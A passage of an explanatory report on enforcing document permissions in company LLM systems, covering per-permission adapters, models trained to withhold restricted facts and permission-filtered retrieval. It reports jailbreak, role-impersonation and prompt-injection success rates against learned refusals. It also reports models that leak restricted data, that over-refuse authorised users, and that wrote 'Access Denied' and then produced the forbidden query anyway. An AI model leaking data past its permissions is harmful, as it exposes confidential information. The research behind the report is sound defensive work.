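An adapter keeps everything it learns behind the same permission, including harmless things. If it learns from the sales documents how the company formats its reports, Chloe gets no benefit from that. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that partitioning parameters is impractical, because it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge from shared general abilities without making the model worse. This is a strong objection to splitting a model after it has trained on everything. Adapters avoid this problem because they are separate from the start, but the SimpleQA results suggest that this reduces general skill.

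Segal, Shabtai and Elovici tried to recover that general skill in *DOMBA* (2024). They had found that training a separate model for each access level could make the models much less useful, because each had too little data. They instead trained two models on documents with different access levels and combined their predicted probabilities using an average that can't rise far above the smaller one. One such average is the harmonic mean, 2pq / (p + q) for probabilities p and q, which is never more than twice the smaller one.

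Suppose only the first model has trained on a secret plan to buy a firm named Norsteel. Both models must continue the sentence "Next year the company will buy", and for simplicity there are only two possible next words.

| Next word | First model | Second model | Harmonic mean | After rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norsteel | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| steel | 10% | 99.9% | 18.2% | 98.9% |

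An ordinary average would give the secret name a probability of about 45%. The harmonic mean reduces this to 0.2%, because one model gives the name a very low probability. Rescaling then raises it to 1.1%, which is one reason to measure exposure, as *DOMBA* does, by how a word's probability changes relative to other words. When both models have learned the same general pattern, both give it a high probability, so the harmonic mean stays high.

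The rule therefore favours what the two models have in common. It doesn't check who is asking, so it would suppress the name for Ana even if she were allowed to know it. It also fails if documents about the purchase are in both training sets, as does the same researchers' later method.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combines larger separate parts with a shared public model. It is a mixture of experts, a model whose layers each contain several parallel networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains one expert on private data alongside a frozen expert from the public model. Because every owner uses the same frozen expert, the new experts learn to work with it, and through it with each other, although none is trained on another owner's data.

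The router has one row of numbers per expert. Each owner starts that row from the average embedding of its own documents and then adjusts it in training. Dropping an expert requires deleting its networks and its row, but no retraining. The researchers tested this with seven datasets that stood in for private collections, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. The full model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion of them for each token. When they removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

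Shi and colleagues report that FlexOlmo improved on the public model by an average of 41% in relative terms. However, average scores across the full set of tests were 42.4 for the public model and 52.4 for FlexOlmo, a smaller gain of about 24%. FlexOlmo also beat the best earlier method of combining separately trained models by about 10%. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the data together averaged 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with about twice as much. The combined model lost some specialised skill. On programming tasks in the full test, it scored 17.2, while the code expert alone scored 21.0.

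Dropping an expert does not completely remove the influence of its data if the developer has used an optional last step, which tunes all the router's rows together on public data while every expert is present. If someone later drops the news expert, the remaining rows still carry a faint trace of it because they adapted to its behaviour. The trace is unlikely to reveal an article, but strict non-interference would require skipping this step or repeating it without the dropped expert. Skipping it lowered the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

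An expert can leak its training data for as long as it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many they could complete almost exactly in at least one of ten attempts. A model that had never seen the documents completed 0.1% of them and the mathematics expert alone completed 1.6%. Combining that expert with the rest of FlexOlmo reduced the figure to 0.7%. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for owners whose data is sensitive, which makes sense for a model that strangers will use. In a company's internal system, making sure the code never switches on an expert for someone who isn't allowed to read its data is more important.

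### Many adapters on one server

Because adapters are small, a company can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different adapter to each request. In *PHLoRA*, Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues name S-LoRA and Nvidia's NIM as systems that can do this. They also show how to extract an adapter from a fully fine-tuned model by comparing its weights with the base model's. This makes an existing model cheaper to serve, but an adapter extracted from a model trained on every file still mixes content from all of them, regardless of permissions.

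IBM Developer, the company's site for programmers, describes putting the permission check in a gateway in front of the model. The gateway authenticates the user, looks up their role and checks whether that role may use an adapter. An engineer's question about database code can go to the engineering adapter, while someone without the right role gets an answer from the base model alone. Because the check happens before the request reaches the model, it is deterministic enforcement in the sense used here, provided that people can't reach the model server another way.

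The extra storage is modest. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that selects adapters according to a key sent with each request. It reports that two adapters and the selecting module amount to 0.79% to 1.34% of the base model's parameters, or about 66 megabytes. But a company with thousands of adapters may not be able to keep them all in memory. AC-LoRA can load them on demand, which saves memory but slows down answers.

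A larger adapter may also reveal more about the data it was trained on. In the key-based system, an attack that used the correct key to infer private details from court records succeeded 19.61% of the time with a rank-4 adapter and 34.55% with a rank-16 adapter. This matters mainly if the company has drawn the domain so broadly that some people with the key aren't allowed to read all the records.

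### Taking access away

Revocation is the clearest advantage over a single fine-tuned model. If Ben leaves the sales team, an administrator removes him from the group, and the gateway stops using the sales adapter for him from his next question onward. If the company must give up a whole collection, it must delete the adapter trained on it and every merged or Union adapter that includes it, along with any backups.

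Changing the permissions on a single document is harder. Suppose Ana removes Ben from the forecast's ACL but lets him keep access to the playbook. The sales adapter was trained on both documents, so the gateway has to stop using it for Ben immediately. The company can then train a new sales adapter on the playbook alone and give him that one. Until it is ready, the forecast is protected, but Ben has no adapter trained on the playbook. The forecast now has the same permissions as the salary table, so the company can train Ana's private adapter on it whenever convenient, since a delay only makes that adapter less useful.

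*SEQR* notes that adapters can be retrained quickly when data has to be deleted, and this is less work than retraining a whole model. For the test datasets in *Permissioned LLMs*, one pass through the data took between a few minutes and a couple of hours on eight high-end graphics processors. A company can reduce the work further by splitting a domain of 10,000 documents among ten adapters, so that deleting one document requires retraining on only about 1,000. Union increases the work, since the company has to retrain every combination that contained the document.

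### Overlapping permissions

These systems work best when permissions divide documents into a few large groups. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not support deep hierarchies of domains with arbitrary overlaps and does not scale well beyond a handful of domains. AC-LoRA likewise assumes that its adapters train on separate sets of documents.

Real permissions often overlap. A contract may be open to the purchasing team, two people in legal and one outside adviser. A company can always create separate domains by making one for each distinct ACL, as in the example with five documents and four domains. But a company with 500 distinct ACLs would then have 500 adapters, many trained on only a few documents, and a manager may have permission to use 300 of them. AC-LoRA makes that number manageable by choosing the most relevant few for each question, but an adapter trained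 on three documents still has too little material to learn much beyond their wording.

The company can instead use fewer, larger domains, but it must again look for good groups of people and documents, on a smaller scale. It can also train several adapters on the same document. For example, the holiday calendar could go into both the sales adapter and the contract adapter, because everyone who may use either one may read it. Each adapter then has more training data, but the company may have to retrain both if the calendar's permissions change.

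## Can a model be trained to withhold what a user may not know?

A company with hundreds of overlapping access lists could avoid separate adapters by training one model on everything. The surrounding program would pass each user's role to the model, which would have to withhold whatever users in that role may not know. Ana and Ben would use the same weights, but only Ana would get an answer about salaries.

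The simplest approach needs no training. An administrator writes the rules into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape et al., 2026) measured how well this works on simulated company records and on clinical notes, with the restricted facts in the model's input rather than its weights. A response counted as a leak if it revealed any fact above the user's access level, even paraphrased or as a rounded figure. GPT-5.1 leaked in 18% of cases on the company records and 27% on the clinical notes. Mistral Large 3 leaked in 29% and 27%. Both models are about a year old and newer ones may do better, but these rates came from ordinary questions, not attempts to get around the rules.

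### Training on roles and answers

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) marked authorised users with a secret key, a string of ten random tokens placed in the system prompt. They trained models on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For a restricted question, the preferred response was a full answer if the key was present and a refusal if it was not.

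In one test, three Llama models first memorised facts about 200 invented authors and then learned to protect the facts about 20 of them. Judging from the published precision and recall, the models still answered about 1%, 11% and 17% of the restricted questions without the key, although they had trained on those same questions. They also refused 2% to 5% of the questions they should have answered. In a second test, which protected medical knowledge in general, the models answered fewer than 1% of the restricted questions and wrongly refused none.

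Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and reported that the models refused every restricted question. This is hard to reconcile with the 11% and 17%, since a model that sometimes answers without a key should sometimes answer with a wrong one. A leaked key is probably a greater danger than a guessed one, because everyone with access shares the same key, and the company would have to train the model to use a new one.

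One key at the start of a prompt is also a small signal. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, spread the signal through the whole question. A small model rewrites each question before the main model receives it, choosing its words according to the user's role. The researchers left the 500 most common words available to both roles and divided the tokens for rarer words at random into two halves, one for each role. If the small model gives the next token w a score of l(w), the program uses

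l(w) if w is common or in the role's half, and l(w) − 10 otherwise.

Lowering a score by 10 makes a token about 22,000 times less likely relative to other tokens. The rewritten question keeps its meaning but carries a statistical trace of the role. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer medical and legal questions for trusted experts and refuse them for everyone else.

Saha and colleagues compared the new method with ordinary fine-tuning on the original questions. Models trained either way refused every forbidden question in held-out samples from the training datasets. On MedQA, a separate set of medical questions, the model refused only 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% after the new method. Ordinary fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to recognise the training datasets rather than medicine. The new method was less reliable with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which refused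 64% of the MedQA questions. The method also made GPT-4o refuse trusted experts on 5% of MedQA questions and 15% of questions from LegalBench, a legal test. The researchers report a 13-fold improvement in GPT-4o's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules.

Training on answers and refusals also leaves out the cases in between, such as when an intern may learn that the company was profitable but not that its revenue was $42.5 million. Srivastav and colleagues trained three open models on full answers and refusals. The models leaked in 51% to 65% of cases, compared with 43% to 58% when the same models had the rules in their prompts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored each response, rewarding the right level of detail for the role and penalising restricted facts. Leaks fell to between 6% and 17% on company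 records and between 10% and 38% on clinical notes. The researchers set adversarial prompts aside as a separate problem.

### Database queries with formal permissions

It is often unclear whether a written answer reveals too much. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* by testing models on database queries. They defined four roles for each database in Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases. The first role could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns of each table, and the fourth very little. A model received a question, the database's structure and a role's permissions, and had to either write a query in SQL, the standard database language, or refuse.

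A query from user u is allowed if and only if every table it uses is in T_u, the set of tables u may read, and every column it uses from each table t is in C_u(t), the set of columns u may read in that table. Ordinary code applied this rule to about 55,000 combinations of question and role to produce the correct decisions.

The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model read the permissions and decided by itself whether to answer. In the second, one model wrote the query without seeing the permissions, and GPT-4o-mini then checked the query against them. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned a model on Spider questions, each paired with a role and the correct query or refusal. The table covers the two models tested in all three designs, with no worked examples in the prompts. "Forbidden requests answered" is the share of forbidden requests that the system let through.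 "Mistaken refusals" is the share of all refusals that should have been answers.

| Model and design | Spider: forbidden requests answered | Spider: mistaken refusals | BIRD: forbidden requests answered | BIRD: mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 42% | 7% | 17% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, separate check | 12% | 13% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8% | 16% | 25% | 43% |
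| Mistral 7B, prompt only | 44% | 36% | 39% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B, separate check | 16% | 9% | 13% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 7% | 6% | 19% | 44% |

Fine-tuning gave the best results on Spider, but much of the benefit disappeared on BIRD, which has larger databases and longer permission lists and was not used in training. The separate check held up better, but its success depended on which model did the checking. When Mistral checked its own queries on Spider, it let through only 4% of forbidden requests, but half of its refusals were mistaken. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini did worse on Spider with the separate check than when it decided alone, with combined scores for precision and recall of 0.78 and 0.83.

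Most errors came from requests that were partly allowed, such as a query that joined a permitted table to a restricted one. In one example, a user who could read employees' names and departments but not their salaries asked for the average salary in each department. The single model wrote the query, while the separate check caught the forbidden column. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query.

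Longer permission lists made every design worse. On BIRD, the combined score for GPT-4o-mini with a separate check fell from 0.90 with short lists to 0.69 with long ones. The leak rates published beside these scores don't match the recall figures, so the trend is more reliable than any one number. Klisura and colleagues did not test adversarial prompts.

The grading method is a reason not to rely on the models, because it shows that a short program can decide every case correctly. Databases have such programs built in. A learned decision is easier to justify when nobody can write the rule that exactly, as with a question about something a model remembers from training.

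### Deciding before answering

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained models to write out an access decision before each answer. The program puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt and attaches labels to any retrieved documents and tools. The model first names the permission that the question requires, then restates the user's permissions, and then decides whether they match. Only after that does it answer or refuse. If X is the input, T the written decision and Y the answer, the model produces them with probability

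π(T, Y | X) = π(T | X) × π(Y | X, T).

In the second factor, the answer depends on both the question and the decision. The training data covered users with the right permissions, users with the wrong ones and members of the public with none. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets that covered facts in the weights, facts in supplied documents and calls to phone tools.

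For users with the right permissions, the models were almost as accurate at choosing tools as models with ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a set of questions across 57 subjects, accuracy was 3 to 10 percentage points lower. Some of that loss may come from mistaken refusals, which the accuracy figures don't separate from wrong answers. On average, the models refused close to 100% of requests from users without the right permissions.

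The adversarial tests used 732 questions about hazardous knowledge and eight kinds of attack, including persuasive rewording and prompts that another model refined automatically. Users with the wrong permissions succeeded in at most 0.27% of cases on all three models. Users with no permissions did equally badly against Llama and Mistral, but against Qwen, the smallest model, they succeeded in 4.5% to 9.1% of cases under seven of the eight attacks and in 6.5% with no attack. The averages don't show that Qwen refused users with the wrong permissions more reliably than users with none, even though wrong permissions are harder to recognize than missing ones.

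Li and colleagues also tested whether the written decision controls the answer. When they inserted a false finding, such as a mismatch for a user who had the right permission, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. This is good evidence that the model acts on what it has written. It also suggests a weakness, because a false approval might be just as effective at getting the model to answer a user who lacks permission, though the experiment tested only false refusals.

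Ordinary code can compare the labels without error, so this step does not require a language model. If a question requires the set of permissions C_req and the user has C_u, the code checks that C_req ⊆ C_u. The model is useful mainly for working out C_req when a question has no label. A company could let the model propose that label and leave the comparison to code, although a wrong label could still cause a leak.

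### Changing the activations

A model's activations are the lists of numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. When prompts contain the same question but different roles, the activations in the middle layers form separate clusters, one per role. Two methods use these clusters to steer a response towards what the role permits, without changing the model's weights.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* starts by averaging the activations from sample questions for each role. Each average serves as an anchor. When a user with role p asks a question, the program measures how far the activation h lies from that role's anchor, c_p. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the program refuses. In between, the program changes the activation to

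h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ(c_j − h),

where the sum covers the roles that the user does not have. The first adjustment pulls the activation towards the permitted anchor and the second pushes it away from the others. The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. They set the first threshold so that 95% of permitted requests in a calibration sample fell below it, which means that about 5% of legitimate requests get an altered answer or a refusal.

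They tested the method on 11,000 synthetic questions from five company departments, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The violation rate was 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% with written rules alone. The violation rate counts restricted words in the output, so it would miss a leak that was worded differently. Attacks in which users pretended to have another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% against written rules.

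Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, trained the adjustment instead of calculating it from averages. They found that a few directions account for most of the difference between roles. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations contain 3,584 numbers, 13 directions captured 80% of the variation. Their method uses a matrix R to reduce an activation h to a short list, z = Rh. For role k it applies a small trained formula to z and adds the change back to the activation:

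h + αRᵀ(W_k z + b_k − z).

Only R, W_k and b_k need training, and they amount to about 0.002% of the model's parameters.

The test data came from a simulated hospital system with four roles and four levels of permission. With the rules in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B leaked restricted details in 9.0% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 42.2%. The better version of the new method reduced this to 0.0% and 2.5%. On Llama, it still returned 81% of the permitted details, the same as the model with no access rules, so it did not reduce leaks by refusing more. Under prompt injection, tested only on Llama, leakage was 1.0%, compared with 14.0% with the rules in the prompt.

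These are among the best results for a learned method, but the restricted record was in the prompt in every case, so they are little evidence of whether a model can withhold secrets stored in its weights. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and describe the method as a way to strengthen existing access control.

### What a small error rate means in use

A leakage rate applies to each request, so repeated attempts raise the chance of a leak. At a rate of 1%, someone who tries 100 independent variants of a question has about a 63% chance of at least one leak, and the chance passes one half at the 69th attempt. At 9%, which is typical of the anchor method under attack, it passes one half at the eighth. If none of 732 test attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate 100 attempts would have about a one-in-three chance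 of producing at least one leak.

Real attempts are not independent. A 1% average leak rate could mean that one question in 100 always leaks and the others never do, so rewording a safe question would achieve nothing. It could also mean that every question leaks occasionally, so someone who keeps trying is likely to succeed eventually. Published averages rarely show which is true. Even without an attack, if 500 employees each ask one question a week that touches on something they are not allowed to know, a 1% rate produces about five disclosures a week.

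### Is a learned refusal access control?

The strongest argument for these methods is that permissions on whole documents are too crude. Srivastav and colleagues point out that one passage may contain both public revenue growth and a confidential acquisition, so a system that can only include or remove the whole passage must either reveal the acquisition or hide the revenue growth. Similarly, if a filter removes an exact revenue figure, the model can't use that figure to tell an intern that the company was profitable. Cost is also an argument for these methods, because one model can serve every role, whereas the number of separate adapters grows with the number of permission combinations. Srivastav and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model in 24 to 30 hours on one graphics processor, and the anchor method requires no training.

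Critics answer that a model trained to refuse still retains what it has learned. SudoLM provides good evidence for this. With the key, its models reproduced the protected facts almost as accurately as before the access training, so the facts were still in the weights. Saha and colleagues cite studies in which prompts and further fine-tuning bypassed learned refusals, and a person with a copy of the weights could try both without limit. Wutschitz and colleagues set a condition called non-interference, which would require the answers Ben gets to stay the same whatever the salary table contains. A model trained on the table might meet this condition if it refused perfectly, but testing could not confirm that it did, because no one can try every prompt.

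The critics are right about secrets such as salaries. Advocates have a better case when someone may know part of a document, because a check on the whole file can't adjust the level of detail. But the company then relies on the model to select what to declassify, and has to accept its error rate. It also has to accept slower policy changes. An administrator can change Ben's role immediately if the role is in the prompt, but reclassifying a subject that the model was trained to treat as public may require new training.

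Klisura and colleagues conclude that sensitive data still needs independent checks, even when a model has been trained to respect permissions. The training is most useful alongside such a check. If someone accidentally leaves the salary table open to the whole company, code that reads the ACL will let Chloe's question through, but a model trained to keep pay within the personnel department may still refuse. The training can also save work. In the paper's simulation, an agent wrote database queries and retried up to three times when one failed. Over 2,000 requests, checking permissions before writing a query cut the calls wasted on forbidden requests from 3,168 to 734 and the average response time from 4.4 seconds to 0.5. The database in such a system can still check every query, so if the model wrongly approves a request, the call is wasted but the data is not released.

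## How does retrieval filter documents by permission?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets ordinary code check permissions before the model receives a passage. This is hard to do well because the search runs on a copy of the documents, whose permissions can go out of date, and because the fastest search methods work poorly when the user isn't allowed to see most of what they find.

### One question, from file to prompt

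*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how retrieval usually works. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits each document into passages and stores their embeddings in a vector index. Suppose Ben then asks how much steel the company expects to sell next quarter. The program finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds the best few to the prompt.

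Retrieval does not filter documents by permission on its own. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), vector databases initially lacked the access controls developed for relational databases over forty years, and early releases of several had no authentication. Someone has to add access control lists (ACLs), and should do so when the program indexes the files.

For example, a preview version of Azure AI Search, Microsoft's service for building search and RAG systems, dated May 2026, can index files from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, together with their permissions. A SharePoint file may have its own ACL or inherit one from its folder, library or site. The indexing program collects the users and groups at each level and works out who can open the file. It must then copy that list onto every passage, because a search returns passages rather than files.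 If the sales forecast is split into 40 passages, the index holds 40 copies of the list. Microsoft warns that if a passage is missing its list, the filter can't return it to the people allowed to see it.

Most lists name groups as well as people. Say the forecast is open to a group called Sales, which contains Ana and Ben. The application sends Ben's question along with an access token, a digital credential that identifies him, and the search service looks up his groups in the company directory. Write P for the identities Ben holds, here {Ben, Sales}, and A(p) for the ACL copied onto passage p. The service may return the passage only if

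A(p) ∩ P ≠ ∅,

which means that the two sets have at least one member in common. As Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* explains, the service adds this condition to every search by itself. The closest permitted passages then go into the prompt.

Azure lists a document's permitted users and groups separately, and a match in either list grants access. Writing "none" in the user list therefore doesn't block the document if the group list still names Sales, and writing "all" opens it to everyone, whatever the other list contains.

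The filter's reliability also depends on how the ACLs identify people. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) recommends matching on permanent directory identifiers. Amazon Quick, a workplace assistant from Amazon's cloud business AWS, uses email addresses. AWS's *Best practices for managing ACLs in knowledge bases* warns that if a company reassigns a former employee's address to a new employee before the ACLs refresh, the new employee may briefly see documents meant for the former one. This can happen only if the former employee never used Quick's chat, because otherwise Quick locks the reassigned address.

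A safe filter returns too little when information is missing. If Azure can't look up a user's groups, it returns an error instead of partly filtered results, and if the application doesn't send the user's token, the search returns only public documents. Two early preview versions instead returned every document to an application that had its own valid credentials but sent no user token, so a programming mistake could expose the whole index. Microsoft changed this in November 2025. Amazon Quick returns nothing if it can't evaluate the permissions.

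Some RAG systems also follow links from one passage to related people, products or documents. They need to check the user's permissions at every step, since a passage the user is allowed to read can lead to a restricted one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a method that makes these checks.

### Filtering after, before or during the search

A linear scan compares the question with every passage. This works for a few thousand passages but is slow for millions, so vector databases use approximate methods. A widely used one, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. A search follows these links towards the question and keeps a queue of the closest passages found so far. A longer queue takes more time but misses fewer passages. The usual measure of quality is recall, the share of the closest permitted passages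 that the search returns.

The easiest way to add permissions is to search as usual and then drop any passages the user isn't allowed to read. This protects the documents because the model receives only what remains, but that may be very little. Suppose a role can read 200 of the 10,000 passages in an index. If those 200 are spread evenly, a search for the five closest passages will return nothing the role can read about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

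The search therefore has to look further. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, call the necessary increase the inflation factor:

λ = passages in the index ÷ passages in it that the role may read = 10,000 ÷ 200 = 50.

A queue of 100 must grow to 5,000 to keep the same recall, which is half of the index. Han and colleagues also fitted a formula for search time on their own machine, using embeddings of 128 numbers each. For n passages and a queue of length q, the time in their units is

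0.0821 × log₂ n + 0.1159 × q + 2.3110.

This gives 15.0 for the short queue and 582.9 for the long one, so the search takes about 39 times as long.

For this role, filtering first would be much better. The program finds the 200 permitted passages and compares the question with each of them, so it can't miss anything. In the tests by Han and colleagues, a linear scan was faster than HNSW for groups of up to roughly 3,000 embeddings. Filtering first loses its advantage as permissions widen, because someone who may read five million passages would have to wait for five million comparisons. Filtering afterwards then adds little work. If a role may read half of the index, λ is only 2 and the queue grows from 100 to 200.

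The inflation factor is accurate only if permitted passages are as common near the question as in the whole index. For real questions, they can be more common or less common. When Ben asks about sales, most of the nearest passages probably come from documents he can open, so a short queue would be enough. If he asks about pay, the nearest passages may all come from the salary table, and even a queue of 5,000 could fill up with forbidden text before the search reaches the holiday calendar.

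Han and colleagues measured this effect by asking questions that resembled data outside the role's permissions. Recall fell to between 0.90 and 0.93 when the system searched a single index and filtered the results afterwards, but stayed at 0.99 or above for methods that searched mainly permitted data. Missing a permitted passage can cause harm even though it leaks nothing. In a hospital, for example, missing a record the doctor is allowed to read could change a patient's treatment.

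The remaining option is to filter during the search, by following links only to permitted passages. Removing forbidden passages can break the network into pieces and leave some permitted passages out of reach. A method called ACORN gives each passage a longer list of neighbours, so that enough permitted ones remain. The most restricted role determines how long the lists must be. In one test collection of a million embeddings, that role could read only about 42, and ACORN would have needed to lengthen every list by a factor of 23,810. Han and colleagues capped the factor at 12 and used linear scans for the most restricted roles. ACORN's recall was then between 0.94 and 0.97, while a lighter version of it stayed below 0.40. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but the problem exists regardless, because one set of links has to serve roles with very different levels of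 access.

### Buying speed with storage

A company can avoid retrieving forbidden passages altogether by building a separate index for each role or person, but this duplicates shared documents. In the small company, Ana may read five documents, Ben three and Chloe two. Three personal indexes would hold ten documents, twice as many as the company has.

Han and colleagues use two ratios to compare designs:

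- **Storage amplification** is the number of stored embeddings, counting copies, divided by the number of distinct ones.
- **Query amplification** is the average cost of a search divided by its cost in an index that holds exactly what the asker may read.

A single shared index has the lowest possible storage amplification, 1, but a high query amplification. Separate indexes have a low query amplification but a higher storage amplification, which is 2 for the small company if the documents are equally long.

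In *HoneyBee*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) looked for a compromise. They simulated companies with 1,000 users and 100 roles, using a million passages from Wikipedia. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a shared index. One index per distinct combination of roles took up to 408 times the storage, because many users held several roles and almost every combination was different, but searches were less than twice as fast as with one index per role. *HoneyBee* therefore splits the data only by role.

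HoneyBee starts with one index for everybody. It then moves roles one at a time from the largest index into a new one, copying any documents that roles in both indexes need. At each step, it chooses the role that saves the most search time for each extra copy. It stops when storage reaches a limit set by the administrator. HoneyBee keeps all of a role's documents in one index because HNSW's search time grows only with the logarithm of the index size, so searching two indexes of 1,000 passages would take about 1.8 times as long as searching one of 2,000. With 1.4 times the storage, HoneyBee answered up to six times faster than a shared index that applied PostgreSQL's built-in row permissions after the search.

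VEDA, the method that Han and colleagues propose, first sorts passages into blocks, each containing all the passages with exactly the same set of permitted roles. If each person in the small company is treated as a role, the blocks match its four security domains, and a search run for Ana would have to visit all four. VEDA uses two operations to reduce the number of blocks a search visits.

Copying duplicates one block's documents in a block with fewer readers. For example, VEDA might copy the sales documents into the salary block. Ana may read everything in the enlarged block, so she can search it without a filter, and Ben still uses the original sales block. VEDA then has to store two extra documents. Merging combines two blocks without keeping a duplicate. If VEDA merged the sales and salary blocks, storage would stay the same, but Ben's searches would now include the salary table, which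 he may not read, so they would need a filter.

VEDA estimates how much search time each operation would save for the storage it uses. It makes the most worthwhile copies first and then turns to merges. Finally, it builds an HNSW index for each large block and leaves small ones for linear scans.

A coordinated search then avoids much of the extra work in mixed indexes. It first searches the data that needs no filter. Suppose the user wants five passages and the fifth-best is at distance 0.30. The search next makes a short first pass through a mixed index, with a queue of normal length. If the fifth-closest passage there, permitted or not, is at 0.35, nothing further away can improve the answer, and the search stops. If that passage is closer than 0.30, the search continues with the longer queue. HNSW is approximate, so this reasoning holds only with high probability. In the tests, at least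 68% of visits to mixed indexes ended after the first pass.

Han and colleagues compared VEDA with HoneyBee and with SIEVE, which analyzes past queries and builds indexes for the filters that would save the most time. The table shows how many times faster VEDA was.

| Collection | Embeddings | Roles | Compared with SIEVE | Compared with HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT-1M (images) | 1,000,000 | 82 | 2.24 | 13.17 |
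| PAPER (text) | 2,029,997 | 87 | 5.60 | 42.61 |
| Amazon book reviews | 212,404 | 64 | 2.61 | 8.69 |

These tests ran on one Apple M4 Max machine with 36 gigabytes of memory and used simulated permissions. Each query came from a user with a single role and resembled data that the role could read. Storage was limited to 1.1 times that of a shared index. The speed-ups are averages over six queue lengths, so they don't compare the methods at equal recall.

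The storage limit probably hurt HoneyBee most. Separate role indexes for these collections would have needed 5 to 15 times the storage, so HoneyBee could split off very little with only 10% extra. Its own best result used 40% extra. VEDA's lead over SIEVE mostly disappeared when users held several roles. Their combined permissions often covered most of the data, so Han and colleagues added a complete shared index for anyone who could read more than 80% of it. With that index, VEDA stayed close to SIEVE at high recall. The test with several roles per user may be more realistic, since office workers usually belong to several groups.

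Planning the layout can be slow. For SIFT-1M, VEDA took between 77 seconds and 22 minutes, depending on the storage limit. EffVEDA, a simplified version, took 2 to 4 seconds and still answered queries 2.22 to 4.19 times faster than SIEVE in the single-role tests. A company with only a few thousand passages doesn't need these methods, because a linear scan over the permitted passages will be quick enough.

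### Copied permissions and live checks

A filter that uses copied ACLs is fast because the lists are stored next to the embeddings, but it enforces the permissions as they were when the program copied them. Microsoft says in its documentation for developers who load documents into Azure themselves that enforcement follows the values last written to the index.

The copied permissions may also be incomplete. Azure's SharePoint indexing doesn't support links that let anyone in the organisation open a file, so some people won't find documents they are allowed to read. It also ignores SharePoint's information management policies, which can restrict access, so it could expose a document to people who shouldn't see it.

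The alternative is to query the source system when a user asks a question. Microsoft recommends this for companies that need SharePoint's full permission rules. SharePoint then runs the search itself and applies its own permissions and sensitivity labels. Google's Gemini Enterprise, a search and assistant product for companies, can either copy documents into its own index or query the source directly, which Google calls federation. Google Cloud says federation avoids storing copies but may give poorer search results, because the product has no index of its own to search.

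Both of Google's options depend on knowing who is asking. Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider* tells customers to connect the system that manages their staff accounts. Gemini Enterprise uses that system to decide which documents it may return. For files loaded from Google's general cloud storage, Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources* requires the company to upload the ACLs itself and turn on access control.

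Amazon Quick combines the two approaches for SharePoint when an administrator has enabled ACLs, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*. Quick first searches its index with the ACLs from the last sync, which produces a short list of candidate documents. It then uses the asker's SharePoint sign-in to check each candidate and drops any that the person can no longer open. Only the remaining documents can contribute to the answer. Users have to sign in to SharePoint about once every 90 days for this check to work.

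This design needs live checks for only a handful of documents, whereas checking an index of a million passages that way would be impractical. According to AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026), the second check guards against ACLs that are out of date or that the system has mapped incorrectly.

A live check that runs after a filter based on copied permissions can only remove documents. If Ana gives Chloe access to the forecast this morning, the old ACL still keeps it out of Chloe's candidates, so the live check never runs on it and Chloe has to wait for the next sync. This is the right trade-off for a security control, because Chloe is briefly inconvenienced but nobody reads anything they shouldn't.

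Quick's research feature doesn't work with collections that use document-level ACLs, and AWS suggests making a separate collection without those ACLs. Everyone who can use that collection can then draw on all of it so, as with a fine-tuned model, the company should share it only with people who may read every document.

### How long a revoked user can still search a document

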